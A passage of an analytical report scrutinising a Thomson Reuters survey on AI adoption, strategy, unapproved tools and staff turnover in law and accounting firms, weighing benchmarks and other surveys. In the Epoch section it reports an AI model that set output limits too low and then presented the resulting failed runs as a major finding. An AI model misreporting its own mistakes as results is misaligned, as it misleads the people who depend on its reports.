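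Firm size could account for some of the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of people at large firms and 30% at small firms are satisfied with AI, whether or not their firm has a strategy. If 80% of the people whose firms have a strategy work at large firms, 62% of them will be satisfied. If only 30% of the people whose firms lack one work at large firms, 42% of them will be. The satisfaction rate is 20 points higher at firms with a strategy, even though strategies have no effect in this example. Size would have to matter far more than this to account for all 44 points, so it is unlikely to be the only explanation.

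Budgets could have a similar effect. A firm that takes AI seriously enough to set a strategy has probably also paid for software, training and technical support, and its staff may be more satisfied because of that spending. The strategy might have prompted the spending and so contributed to the result, but a rival that copied the strategy without the budget would see less benefit than it expected.

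The same respondent also answered both questions. According to the report's note on its research, Thomson Reuters asked people which single path best describes their organisation's current direction on AI. A lawyer who enjoys using AI may have read the firm's plans closely, while a frustrated colleague may say that there is no plan. The answers also depend on the wording of the question. In law firms, 11% say their firm has not stated a strategic ambition for AI, but 20% say it has no AI strategy in practice. Since few organisations track their return on AI, the answers about whether it meets expectations are mostly opinions as well.

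Success with AI may also lead to a strategy, rather than result from one. If three people at a tax firm try AI on client letters and it works well, the partners may extend it to everyone and call that a strategy. Another firm may quietly drop the subject after a failed trial. A later survey would find satisfied staff at the firm with a strategy and dissatisfied staff at the firm without one, even though the trial results came first at both firms.

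Thomson Reuters made a similar comparison in 2025, when organisations with a visible AI strategy were twice as likely as others to see AI-driven revenue growth. It reported that only a quarter had one. A rise from 25% to 2026's 83% would be extraordinary, so "visible" in 2025 was probably a stricter standard than "named" in 2026. Both comparisons have the same weakness.

### How to separate the explanations

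Thomson Reuters could test some of these explanations with little extra work. It already divides tax and audit firms by number of employees, so it could compare respondents at firms of the same size with and without a strategy. It could also ask managers about the strategy and their staff about the results, so that the same person doesn't answer both questions. Following the same firms for several years would show whether the strategy or the good results came first.

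An experiment would give the clearest answer. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that random assignment lets researchers interpret the difference between two groups as the effect of the treatment. For example, an accounting network with 60 offices could randomly choose 30 to get help with an AI strategy now, while the other 30 wait a year. It would have to randomize offices rather than individuals because colleagues in one office share a strategy. Both groups would need the same tools and training budget, or the results would also reflect differences in spending. The researchers could then compare how long a tax return takes and how many errors reviewers find, without relying on anyone's opinion of AI.

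### The five steps of ADKAR

As a remedy, Thomson Reuters recommends ADKAR, a change management framework named after its five steps: awareness, desire, knowledge, ability and reinforcement. Staff need all five before a new way of working can last. The report calls the framework "established" but cites no evidence that organisations using it get better results.

Awareness means people know the plan and what it requires of them. Of those with a mismatch, 30% say there is no shared understanding. Thomson Reuters advises leaders to give people in each role specific examples of how their work should change. A senior associate at a law firm, for instance, might spend less time on research and more on interpreting AI's output and advising clients.

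Desire means people want the change to succeed. To support this point, Thomson Reuters uses its inconsistent figures for the share of professionals who would prefer a different AI direction from their employer's. It advises leaders to admit the trade-offs. It also believes direct managers and colleagues persuade people far more than official announcements do, but gives no figure for this.

Knowledge means that people know how to work in the new way, and 43% of those with a mismatch say people don't. Other surveys also suggest that training is patchy. ZipRecruiter's *More Jobs, Higher Bar* (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 US hiring managers and recruiters in June. Of these, 22% said their company has mandatory AI training for everyone, 23% said it trains only certain departments, 34% said it offers optional resources and 17% said it offers nothing. Yet 57% expect more productivity from their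 workers because of AI. In law, the software company 8am's *Legal Industry Report 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals, found that fewer than half of firms train staff in responsible AI use.

Ability means that people can put the knowledge into practice. As evidence, the report cites the 18% of professionals with professional-grade AI who do not use it, and the 21% of those with company-wide AI tools who do not use them. Non-use is a poor measure of ability, because a tax adviser may leave a tool alone when a client forbids it, another tool works better or the week is all meetings. About four in five people with access do use the tools.

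Reinforcement means the change lasts after the first enthusiasm fades. The report gives no survey figure for this step. It advises employers to ask whether people can name something they now do differently, instead of counting how many use AI. That is good advice, although the survey's most prominent figure, the 74% who use AI several times a week, is such a count.

The most common of the four reasons, cited by 47%, is that the tools are missing. ADKAR's five steps describe what people need to know, want and do, so none of them fits this reason well. Ability comes closest, but the report illustrates it with people who have tools and don't use them.

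### Whether training and redesigned work help

The OECD's *Making AI work* (2026) reports that workers who receive training are far more likely to say AI has improved their performance and working conditions. But as with the comparison between 66% and 22%, the difference may not be due to training alone. Employers that pay for training may also have better tools and managers, and keen workers are more likely to sign up for a course.

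Stronger evidence comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), which covers more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which would distort a simple comparison between adopters and other firms. The study therefore matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the American firms' rate of AI adoption to measure the European firm's exposure to the technology, since the European firm's own success cannot have caused that rate. By this method, AI raised output per worker by 4% on average, mostly at medium and large firms. That is far more than most executives estimate.

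The same research found larger gains at firms that also invested in training, software and data. An extra percentage point of spending on training amplified AI's effect on productivity by 5.9%, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. If that is a proportional increase, it would turn a 4% gain into about 4.2%. The matching with American firms addresses the choice to adopt AI, but not the choice of how much to spend on training. Well-run firms may spend more, so good management may explain some of the larger gains.

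An experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. shows that a prescribed way of working can backfire. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) divided 388 employees into pairs and gave everyone Copilot, an AI assistant made by Microsoft, the researchers' employer. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in its part of the company. Half the pairs could work however they liked, while the other half had to discuss the plan on a video call and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

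The pairs with the prescribed method did much worse. They scored an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the others, and 27% of them produced no document, compared with 4% of the others. This was partly for a practical reason, as 23 of the 62 pairs for which the researchers had enough information never managed to meet.

The comparison has some flaws. All the pairs with the prescribed method worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, but tiredness would need to have about three times its largest known effect to explain the difference. An AI model graded the documents and tended to favour long ones, and adjusting for length reduced the difference from 5.0 points to 3.3. The experiment also tested one method on its first day, and people might have improved with practice.

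Farach and colleagues then tested two kinds of training. One group learned how to operate Copilot, while the other learned to treat it as a "thought partner" by giving it context and going back and forth with it. On an individual writing task afterward, the second group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the first 17.3, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was also too easy, since 68% of the documents got full marks. In a later analysis, the researchers found that 77% of the second group's documents got full marks, compared with 62% of the first group's. But 55% of the second group and 37% of the first handed in nothing, so the people who finished may not be typical. Because everyone received some training, the experiment cannot show whether training is better than none.

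In interviews for Harbor's *Insights to Action 2026* (2026), some law firm leaders said that training alone does not change behaviour. Harbor, a consultancy for law firms, argues that help built into the work itself does change it.

The best evidence for reorganising work comes from startups. *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing young companies. The researchers showed some of them how other firms had reorganised work around AI, which prompted them to look for uses in more parts of the business. Those companies found 44% more uses for AI than the rest and completed 12% more tasks. They were also 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high.

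The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of companies, so the typical startup probably gained much less than the average. Startups also have fewer old procedures to undo than an established law firm, and their founders can change everyone's work quickly. Still, the experiment measured business results such as revenue, and the treated startups received only information. It supports Thomson Reuters' advice to give people specific examples of changed work.

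It also raises a problem for ADKAR, which starts from a plan that leaders already have and then brings staff into line with it. The INSEAD researchers describe an earlier difficulty, the "mapping problem" of discovering where in a firm's work AI creates value. Leaders of a law or accounting firm may not know this either. If they don't, better communication and training could spread a bad plan more efficiently, and the firm may do better to collect examples from elsewhere and let staff look for uses that suit their own work.

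## Whether the available tools are good enough, and the use of unapproved ones

Thomson Reuters can blame employers only if the tools are good enough. If they aren't, better management will close only part of the value gap. In the report's foreword, Hasker wrote that the technology had not failed, but that organisations had not changed around it.

He considers only the specialised tools ready, and his company sells them. In the same foreword, he rules out general-purpose AI for high-stakes work. So it matters whether specialised tools do better than general ones, and whether either kind is reliable enough for work that goes to a client.

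### What professionals ask of a tool

Nearly all respondents want AI tools to offer confidentiality, authoritative content and reasoning that they can explain. Confidentiality depends largely on the contract and the technical set-up, so a model that is acceptable through a firm's business account can be unacceptable through an employee's free one. Authoritative content depends on what the tool can search, such as a publisher's database of court decisions. Explainable reasoning depends partly on the model and partly on whether the tool displays its sources.

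This list omits accuracy. A tool could keep a contract confidential, cite a real court decision and explain its reasoning clearly, but still misread the decision.

Thomson Reuters reports that 41% of respondents who use AI at work have no access to tools that meet these conditions. At least 74% of all respondents use AI at work, since that many use it several times a week. The 41% are therefore 30% to 41% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 550 to 745 people.

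Some of them may have better tools than the figure implies. In its press release, Thomson Reuters describes the same 41% as lacking "professional-grade tools", which is a type of product. A lawyer might truthfully report having no such product but have a secure business version of a general assistant, connected to the firm's own library of contracts, that meets all three conditions.

If the 41% is roughly right, it supports Thomson Reuters' criticism of employers, who could have bought suitable tools and did not. It also fits the most common reason respondents gave for strategies never reaching daily work, which is that the tools are not in place. But the people in this group judge AI by the tools they have, which are not ready by Thomson Reuters' own standard.

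### How legal products compare with ChatGPT

Early tests gave lawyers good reason to distrust both general-purpose chatbots and specialist legal research tools. Stanford researchers found that the chatbots made up false information in response to 58% to 82% of legal queries, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute. Legal publishers then released research tools that look up documents before answering, and claimed that this method avoids invented answers. In 2024 a Stanford team led by Varun Magesh tested several of these tools, including Thomson Reuters products, and found false or wrongly sourced answers to at least one query in six. The tested versions are now two years old, so the results are weak evidence about today's products.

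A more recent comparison is *VLAIR*, a study of legal research published in October 2025 by Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems. Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law, along with model answers. Vals AI put the questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

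Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and suitability for a client or colleague 10%. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked every score of zero.

The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT came last among the AI products, even though its accuracy when it gave an answer was 80%, the same as the average for the legal products. It was more accurate than the legal products on five of the ten question types and equally accurate on a sixth.

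The legal products beat ChatGPT by an average of 6 points on citing sources. Sources count for 40% of the score, so this accounts for 2.4 points of their overall lead, probably most of it. A lawyer would notice the difference when checking an answer, because a relevant and valid citation is quicker to confirm. ChatGPT's sources were better only on questions that needed the latest information. It searches the open web, while legal products often search only their own databases.

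The test gives some support to Hasker's preference for specialised tools, but their advantage was in the sources rather than in accuracy. All the products lost about a fifth of the marks for accuracy, and Hasker says that "almost right" is not good enough.

The lawyers did worse overall, but the scoring may have counted against them because they tended to write shorter answers, which could miss elements in the reference answers. They still did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI concluded that they were better at work that required context and judgment.

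Vals AI reports in its study that AI beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, they did so by an average of 9. Over all the questions, those margins would put AI about 21 points ahead. Its actual lead was between 5 and 9 points, so Vals AI must have calculated the margins in some other way, and they should be treated with caution.

The choice of products is a bigger weakness. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). A company with good results has little reason to hide them, so the published scores may overstate how well legal AI performs as a whole. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent.

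CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' own product, was not among the four products either. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* points to an earlier Vals AI study that did include it, but that study covered seven tasks other than legal research. The 2025 results are therefore no evidence for or against CoCounsel. At least one of the tested companies is also a Vals AI customer.

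The test covered only part of a lawyer's work. It did not include drafting court documents or producing formatted citations, as LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) pointed out. Each question was also asked only once, with no follow-up, whereas a lawyer would normally refine it after seeing the first answer.

### What newer models can do

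General-purpose models have improved a great deal since Vals AI collected its answers in July 2025. Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranks 149 models on a collection of legal reasoning tasks. On 1 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, but still got about one answer in nine wrong. The next two models were within 0.3 points of it. Error rates on unfamiliar problems may be higher, because the tasks are public and some may have been in the models' training data.

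Longer jobs are harder for AI tools. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help build and test AI, has a benchmark of investment banking, corporate law and management consulting tasks that would take a person several hours. The best model listed in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, scored 75.5%, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. That score combines the three fields, so the model could do better or worse in law alone.

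For accounting, Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes a test of 100 tasks released in March 2026. The tasks include reconciling accounts, preparing audit papers and deciding how to treat an item for tax. Practising accountants wrote the marking criteria, and an AI model applies them. Like the other two tests, this one covers general-purpose models, not specialised products, so it cannot show whether an accountant would get more accurate work by paying for a tax tool.

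The distinction between professional-grade and general-purpose AI is also becoming less clear. On 15 October 2026, Microsoft launched a legal version of its Copilot assistant with more than 20 skills, including contract review and drafting. According to Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, Microsoft was the fourth large AI company in five months to build a set of legal tools. By that count, the launches began around May, after Thomson Reuters had finished its survey. A respondent who had no professional-grade AI in April may now have a product marketed as professional-grade, from a company that also makes general-purpose AI.

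Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, ran a test closer to the conditions of a real job. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Its staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that, in October, the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average.

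Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% figure does not mean the models could do 65% of the job. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then it presented those failures as a major finding about the models. A manager who read only the conclusions could easily have believed it.

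Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because AI now usually does it acceptably on the first try.

Epoch's results help to explain why individual gains shrink before they reach a firm's accounts, though none of its tasks involved legal or tax advice. Hong and colleagues point out that someone still has to find and correct each mistake. A lawyer may take nearly as long to check a contract with one wrong clause in ten as a contract with three in ten.

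On this evidence, AI can draft much professional work if a competent person checks it, but it cannot yet do most of that work alone. Thomson Reuters is probably right that many organisations could get far more from the existing tools. But some of the gap would remain even at a perfectly managed firm, because people would still have to check the AI's work.

### Working around the employer

Staff with poor tools can use unapproved ones instead of waiting for their employer or leaving. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 34% of professionals (about 617 people) use unapproved AI tools, compared with about 397 who are considering leaving. Opening a personal chatbot account is a much smaller step than changing jobs. It takes a few minutes and closes part of the value gap the same day.

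Use of unapproved tools rises to 41% among people who say their organisation is moving too slowly on AI, according to Thomson Reuters. The company gives no figure for everyone else, but it depends on how many respondents find their organisation too slow. If half do, 27% of the others use unapproved tools. If only a third do, the figure is about 30%. People who find their organisation too slow are therefore more likely to use unapproved tools, but more than a quarter of the others probably use them too.

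Professionals may use unapproved tools for reasons other than the quality of the approved ones. Thomson Reuters mentions convenience, curiosity and pressure to keep up. Using outside tools could also cause dissatisfaction with the employer's, since someone who has used a good chatbot at home for six months may start to find the office slow by comparison.

Both percentages are hard to interpret without the wording of the question. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a better presentation title counts the same as one who uploads a client's medical records. At a firm with no AI policy, staff may describe every tool as unapproved, even though nobody has forbidden any. But some people will not admit to breaking rules even in a survey, so the true share could be higher than 34%. The figure for tax and audit firms is almost the same, at 35%, but it comes from the same survey, so it is not independent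 confirmation.

It is also unclear whether unapproved use makes people more or less likely to leave. A tax adviser who secretly uses a good tool may be content to stay at a firm with bad ones, or may get tired of hiding it and look for an employer that allows it. Thomson Reuters could find out by comparing the share of people considering leaving among those who use unapproved tools and those who don't.

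### What can go wrong in client work

Suppose an associate at a law firm has until morning to summarise an 80-page draft contract for the sale of a company. The firm has no suitable tool, so the associate uploads the contract to a personal chatbot account.

At that point the client's information has left the firm. The chatbot's maker holds it under terms that the associate accepted and the firm has never seen. Depending on those terms and the account's settings, the maker may keep the text or use it to train later models. The firm doesn't know this has happened, so it cannot have the text deleted or warn the client. If the sale is still secret, even the names in the contract are sensitive.

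The summary may then contain a mistake. An approved tool can make the same mistake, but here the partner reviewing the summary believes a person wrote it. A tired associate might overlook a clause but would almost never invent one, complete with a number and heading, so the partner has no particular reason to check for invented clauses.

Finally, Thomson Reuters warns in its paper for tax and audit firms that unapproved use leaves no log of what the tool received, what it produced or whether anyone checked the result. If a regulator or an unhappy client later challenges the work, the firm may be unable to explain how AI was used in it. The firm also cannot look for the same error in other files, because it does not know which ones involved the tool.

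The best-known case of this kind is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. The passenger's New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had only limited access to federal cases through his firm's research subscription, so he used ChatGPT. It produced several court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real and relied on its answer that they were. A colleague signed the brief without checking the citations.

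The airline's lawyers told the court they could not find the decisions, but Schwartz and his colleague stood by them for weeks. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. The case made the lawyers known around the world.

Many others have made the same mistake since. According to Vals AI, by October 2025 practitioners worldwide had submitted AI-assisted court documents with invented citations or faulty legal analysis in more than 370 reported cases. That count does not separate approved tools from unapproved ones. It also leaves out most of what could go wrong, because it covers only court documents, which are public and which opponents check for errors. Nobody outside the firm checks a memo to a client in the same way, and a leak of confidential data may never be discovered.

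Better tools would solve some of these problems. An approved tool keeps client data under the firm's control if the contract is suitable, and can log each use. A legal database would have given Schwartz real decisions to cite, but he would still have had to read them, since a real decision may not support the argument.

Thomson Reuters advises firms to treat unapproved use as a sign of where their tools fall short. It argues that approving one professional-grade tool, with clear guidance, reduces the risk more than a broad policy without an approved tool. That is plausible, but the company does not report whether people with an approved tool use unapproved ones less. It advises small practices to write a single page that covers what the tool is for, who is accountable for its output before a client sees it, and what to do when nobody can verify a result. This advice would work with any supplier's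 product.

### AI tools as a condition of taking a job

Thomson Reuters also found that 62% of respondents would consider access to professional-grade AI a factor in accepting a new job. But someone could consider AI access, along with the commute and the quality of the office, and still take the job that pays most.

Far fewer would refuse a job over it. Among people who already use professional-grade AI, 32% would turn down a role that did not offer it, compared with 12% of those who have no access. In tax and audit firms, 26% of all respondents would do so. About two-thirds of users did not say they would refuse, although Thomson Reuters concludes that once professionals have seen what such tools can do, "they won't work without it".

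The comparison also leaves out the 18% of people with professional-grade AI who don't use it, who presumably care less about having it in their next job. If none of them would refuse a role without it, about 26% of everyone with access would refuse, not 32%, and the gap between people with and without access would shrink from 20 points to 14.

Experience with the tool may explain part of what remains, but users probably differed from other people before they tried it. Those who like AI are more likely to ask for a licence, join a trial or choose an employer known for its technology. They may also do the kind of work where AI helps most, such as searching through long documents. And if they work at large, prosperous firms, they can expect more job offers and be choosy about where they work.

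Enthusiasm for AI could explain the whole difference only if it were much more common among users than among people without access. For example, if 40% of AI enthusiasts and 5% of other people would refuse such a job, whatever tools they have now, enthusiasts would have to make up 77% of users but only 20% of people without access to produce the published figures. The 40% and 5% rates are invented, but the example suggests that enthusiasm is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

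The question also means different things to the two groups. Users have to imagine giving up something they rely on, and people tend to value things more once they have them. People without access have to judge a product they may know only from advertisements.

If a firm had too few licences for everyone who wanted one, it could measure the tool's own effect by allocating them by lottery and asking both groups the same question six months later. To find out how much people value the tool, it could ask each person to choose between two hypothetical jobs, one with professional-grade AI and one with a higher salary. The choice would have no real consequences, but picking the AI job when it pays $5,000 less would be more convincing evidence of a real preference.

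The figures suggest that good tools help an employer keep the people who use them, since some of those people would reject a rival that had none. The evidence that bad tools drive people away is weaker. Only about one in eight professionals without professional-grade AI would insist on it in their next job, so its absence is unlikely to be the main reason for most of those thinking of leaving.

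## Why AI makes some professionals want to leave

A lack of good tools is one of several reasons for leaving over AI, and some of the others are nearly the opposite. One lawyer may want to leave because the firm has banned AI, another because the firm bought an expensive tool and raised everyone's targets without giving anyone time to learn it. A tax adviser who enjoys hard problems may resent spending the day correcting AI drafts, and a junior auditor may expect AI to take over the job and want to leave first.

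All four could say they were thinking of leaving over AI, and a survey could group them together, but their employers would need different remedies. More AI might persuade the lawyer whose firm has banned it to stay, but give the tax adviser another reason to leave.

### Impatience with slow employers

Thomson Reuters mainly describes people who get too little from AI. In its account, mid-career professionals use AI heavily, grow impatient with employers that adopt it slowly, and look for employers that move faster.

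The most impatient respondents are those who want AI to completely rebuild their organisation's services. Of these, 61% use AI several times a day, compared with 44% of all respondents, and 55% say their organisation is moving too slowly. One in five of them is considering a move within two years, which is no higher than the average and suggests that impatience is not what drives people to leave.

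The figures for mid-career professionals are also weak evidence of impatience. Impatient people ought to be the first to leave, but these figures stand out from the average over two years and hardly at all over 12 months.

A direct test would compare how many people are considering leaving among those who find their organisation too slow and those who don't. Thomson Reuters reported a separate figure for the first group's use of unapproved tools, but not for how many of them are considering leaving.

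Adopting AI faster might not satisfy these professionals. When Thomson Reuters asked what they most want from AI, their answers split almost evenly between getting time back and finding more meaning in their work. Only a few put money or career advancement first. A law firm could adopt AI quickly but fill every saved hour with more contracts, leaving its lawyers with no more time or meaning than before. The report also describes professionals who ask why AI benefits their organisation but not them personally.

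### Disagreement over what AI is for

Thomson Reuters also asked respondents about three directions an organisation could take: using AI to free experts for harder work, to handle more work, or to rebuild its services. Respondents chose the one that best described their organisation and the one they would prefer. Those whose two answers differed were almost twice as likely as the rest to be considering leaving within 12 months, which is the survey's best evidence that AI affects whether professionals want to leave.

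Unlike the 24%, this result has a comparison group. But it doesn't show that people leave because they want more AI. The mismatch could be between a litigator who wants more time for difficult cases and a firm that wants more cases per lawyer, or between an accountant and a firm she thinks is changing too much. The most popular preference, chosen by 52%, was to free experts for harder work, and the people who chose it were the most likely to find their organisation's pace about right.

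The size of the mismatched group is unclear because Thomson Reuters gives two figures for it, 35% and "nearly half". One guess is that the lower figure leaves out people whose organisation has no direction for AI, since counting them as mismatched would bring the total to about 46% of all respondents. Alternatively, someone may have confused two results, since the report also gives 35% as the share of people whose organisation's strategy does not match daily practice.

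Either figure allows a rough estimate of how much the disagreement could matter. About 12% of all respondents are considering leaving within 12 months because of AI or despite it. The table shows what that implies for people with and without a mismatch.

| Share with a mismatch | How much likelier they are to consider leaving | Considering leaving, with a mismatch | Considering leaving, without one |
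|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.9 times | 17% | 9% |
| 48% | 2 times | 16% | 8% |

In both cases, about five in six people who disagree with their employer's direction are not considering leaving within a year. If those who disagree were only as likely to consider it as everyone else, there would be about 50 to 70 fewer potential leavers, out of roughly 215. Even if disagreement caused the whole difference, it would account for a quarter to a third of potential leavers, or 3% to 4% of everyone surveyed.

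Employers' AI failures may have less effect on quitting than the finding suggests, because people who are unhappy at work tend to disagree with their employer about many things. A lawyer passed over for promotion may dislike the partners' AI plans, new office and choice of clients. Better AI plans would not remove that lawyer's main reason for leaving.

### Leaving because there is too much AI

Other surveys have found many people who want less AI. The job site ZipRecruiter surveyed workers in general for *Better Work, More to Learn* and found that 82.5% use AI at least to some extent. *AI makes work more enjoyable* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 25.1% of workers plan to leave because of how their employer "views or uses AI".

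The two results are almost the same size, but ZipRecruiter's includes people with opposite complaints. Tilo reports that 30.5% of workers want less AI in their next job and 20.4% want more. If the people planning to leave split in the same proportion, about 15% of all workers plan to leave for a job with less AI and 10% for a job with more. An employer that responded to the 25.1% by adopting AI faster would then displease most of these people.

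Wanting less AI doesn't always mean disliking it. In the same survey, 52.2% said AI had made their work more enjoyable, rising to 76.5% among directors, vice presidents and other senior leaders. Among those leaders, 83.5% had access to training, compared with 45.3% of entry-level workers. The people who decide how a company uses AI may therefore have a much better experience of it than those who have to follow their decisions. SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from an American association of human resources professionals, found that 45% of entry-level and early-career staff feel pressure to use AI.

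ZipRecruiter's respondents do many kinds of work, so the survey is only a loose guide to law and accounting. Scientists and engineers are a closer match because their work also requires skills that take years to learn. The recruitment company SThree had the polling firm YouGov survey 4,126 of them online in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan between July and September 2026. In SThree's *Scientists and engineers leaving jobs that AI has changed*, 16% said they had seen colleagues leave in the past year after AI changed their work "beyond recognition", and 37% thought their organisation was introducing technologies such as AI too quickly to consider the effect on people's roles.

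Lawyers and accountants may resemble these respondents, but the 16% cannot be compared with the 24%, because it measures how many people have noticed a departure, and many people can notice the same one. If each respondent would notice any of 20 colleagues leaving, and such departures were spread evenly, 16% would have seen at least one even if fewer than 1% of staff had left for this reason. Respondents were also judging other people's motives, and a chemist who blames AI when talking to colleagues may give the new employer a different reason, such as salary.

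When SThree asked about other AI-related departures, 14% of respondents said they had seen colleagues leave over reduced career progression and 13% over unsustainable workloads. Both problems could occur at an employer that uses AI heavily, so neither result supports the idea that people leave because their employer is too slow to adopt AI.

### Why frontline workers are a poor comparison

The most alarming figure comes from frontline workers, whose jobs have little in common with a lawyer's. UKG, which sells software for managing staff, surveys them every year with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. UKG's *More Perspectives from the Frontline Workforce* (2025) describes them as people who often have to be at a specific place at a specific time to serve customers or make products. They include nurses, shop assistants and warehouse workers. Unlike a lawyer, who can usually ignore an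 AI drafting tool for an afternoon, a warehouse worker cannot ignore software that sets the next shift.

UKG's 2025 study of 8,200 workers in ten countries linked AI to less burnout. Davison (2026) reports in *Frontline workers using AI less likely to burn out* that 41% of those who used AI were burned out, compared with 54% of those who did not. The study also put burnout among all frontline workers at 76%. The combined rate for the two groups can't exceed 54%, so UKG must have used a stricter measure of burnout to compare them.

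The comparison may also reflect where people live. In India, 84% of frontline workers use AI, compared with 28% in the United States and 27% in Canada, so Indian workers make up a much larger share of AI users than of non-users. If people in India are less likely to report burnout for some other reason, AI users will seem less burned out even if AI has no effect.

A survey by UKG and Workplace Intelligence of about 7,400 frontline workers and 1,770 executives in ten countries found much more anger. *Gen Z workers ready to quit over AI* (Blake, 2026) reports that 58% of the youngest workers, Generation Z, planned to leave because AI had made their work worse. That figure covers only frontline workers at companies that use AI, although the headline refers to Gen Z workers in general.

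Among frontline workers of all ages, 65% said AI had made their job harder, while 91% of executives said it was making frontline jobs easier. Blake reports that 78% of the workers said their company was using AI the wrong way, and 59% said their employer had never asked how it affected them. These complaints are mainly about how employers introduce AI, much like Thomson Reuters' criticism of strategies that never reach daily work.

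The two studies' findings on burnout seem to conflict, since 49% of AI users in the newer study said AI had increased their workload and contributed to their burnout. Both findings could be true if AI users are less burned out than other workers on average, but those who are burned out blame AI. The technology and the way companies use it may also have changed between the studies. Neither finding is strong evidence about accountants, who usually have more control over how they work.

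### Fear for a job or a career

Professionals may also want to leave because they expect AI to replace them. The evidence is better for accountants because their professional bodies survey them directly. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) surveyed 11,389 finance professionals in 160 countries for *Global talent trends 2026*. Of these, 51% worry about AI's effect on their jobs, and the youngest worry most.

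In ACCA's survey, respondents who expect their next job to be with another employer were less likely to feel secure in their current role than those who expect to move within their organisation (56% compared with 74%). But ACCA asked about job security in general, so some respondents may feel insecure for reasons other than AI, such as their company losing money. AI also threatens the same tasks at every accounting firm, so moving to a competitor would not protect accountants much.

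Fear can also keep people from leaving. According to Tilo, ZipRecruiter described fearful workers as "hugging tightly" to their jobs and expected many to move only when hiring recovers. In ACCA's survey, only 37% of respondents thought they could easily find another role within six months.

In the Thomson Reuters survey, 48% of respondents were concerned about how AI affects the development of independent judgment, and 45% about how it affects learning through experience. Legal professionals expected AI to add 1.7 years to the time it takes to develop judgment that others trust, while tax professionals expected it to shorten that time by a year.

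In tax and audit firms, 29% of those with a value gap are considering leaving within two years, compared with an estimated 18% in law firms and government departments. This suggests that slower careers are not a major reason for leaving, because if they were, lawyers should be keener to go than accountants.

ACCA found that accountants with fewer opportunities to develop AI skills were more likely to expect to leave, which fits Thomson Reuters' account better. Only 43% said their employer offered AI training, up from 32% a year earlier. But employers who offer little AI training may also offer little else, so the lack of training may not be why people expect to leave. Accountants who were unhappy with their pay, or who thought their organisation's culture was getting worse, were also more likely to expect to leave.

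### How many would consider leaving anyway

At any given time, many professionals are thinking about leaving their jobs, whatever their employer does with AI. The recruitment company Robert Half found that 46% of American professionals planned to look for a new job in the second half of 2026, according to Recruiting Headlines' *The AI Ripple Effect* (2026). That was up from 38% in the first half of the year and 27% a year earlier.

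The most common motive was better benefits (47%), followed by career advancement (43%), remote work (39%), higher pay (35%) and burnout (26%). Recruiting Headlines did not list AI as a motive, but AI could have contributed to some of these. For example, someone whose workload grew because of AI might answer "burnout".

Many accountants also expect to move. In ACCA's survey, 62% expected to change roles within two years, including 38% within 12 months. Some of those moves would be promotions or transfers, and 52% of all respondents expected their next role to be with another employer. If that share is the same among people who expect to move soon, about 32% of accountants expect to join another employer within two years, and about 20% within 12 months. The true shares could be higher, because the 18% who were not planning to move probably had less reason to name an outside employer.

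That 32% estimate is slightly above the 29% that Thomson Reuters found in tax and audit firms. So the share of accountants considering leaving in a survey about AI failures is about what one would expect from a survey about careers. The Thomson Reuters figure may even be low, since more people probably consider changing employers than expect to do it.

The comparison is rough because the samples differ. ACCA's respondents include accountants in countries such as Nepal, Kenya and Zambia, where career prospects may differ greatly from those in the United States. ACCA's survey does not cover lawyers, and Recruiting Headlines gives no separate figure for them, so the normal level at law firms could be higher or lower than among accountants.

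An employer cannot add the 24% to the usual share of staff who are considering leaving, because the two groups may overlap. In a firm of 100 accountants, 30 might already be considering leaving over pay, hours or promotion. If a survey then found 24 who see an AI value gap and are considering leaving, all 24 could be among those 30, and the total would be 30 rather than 54.

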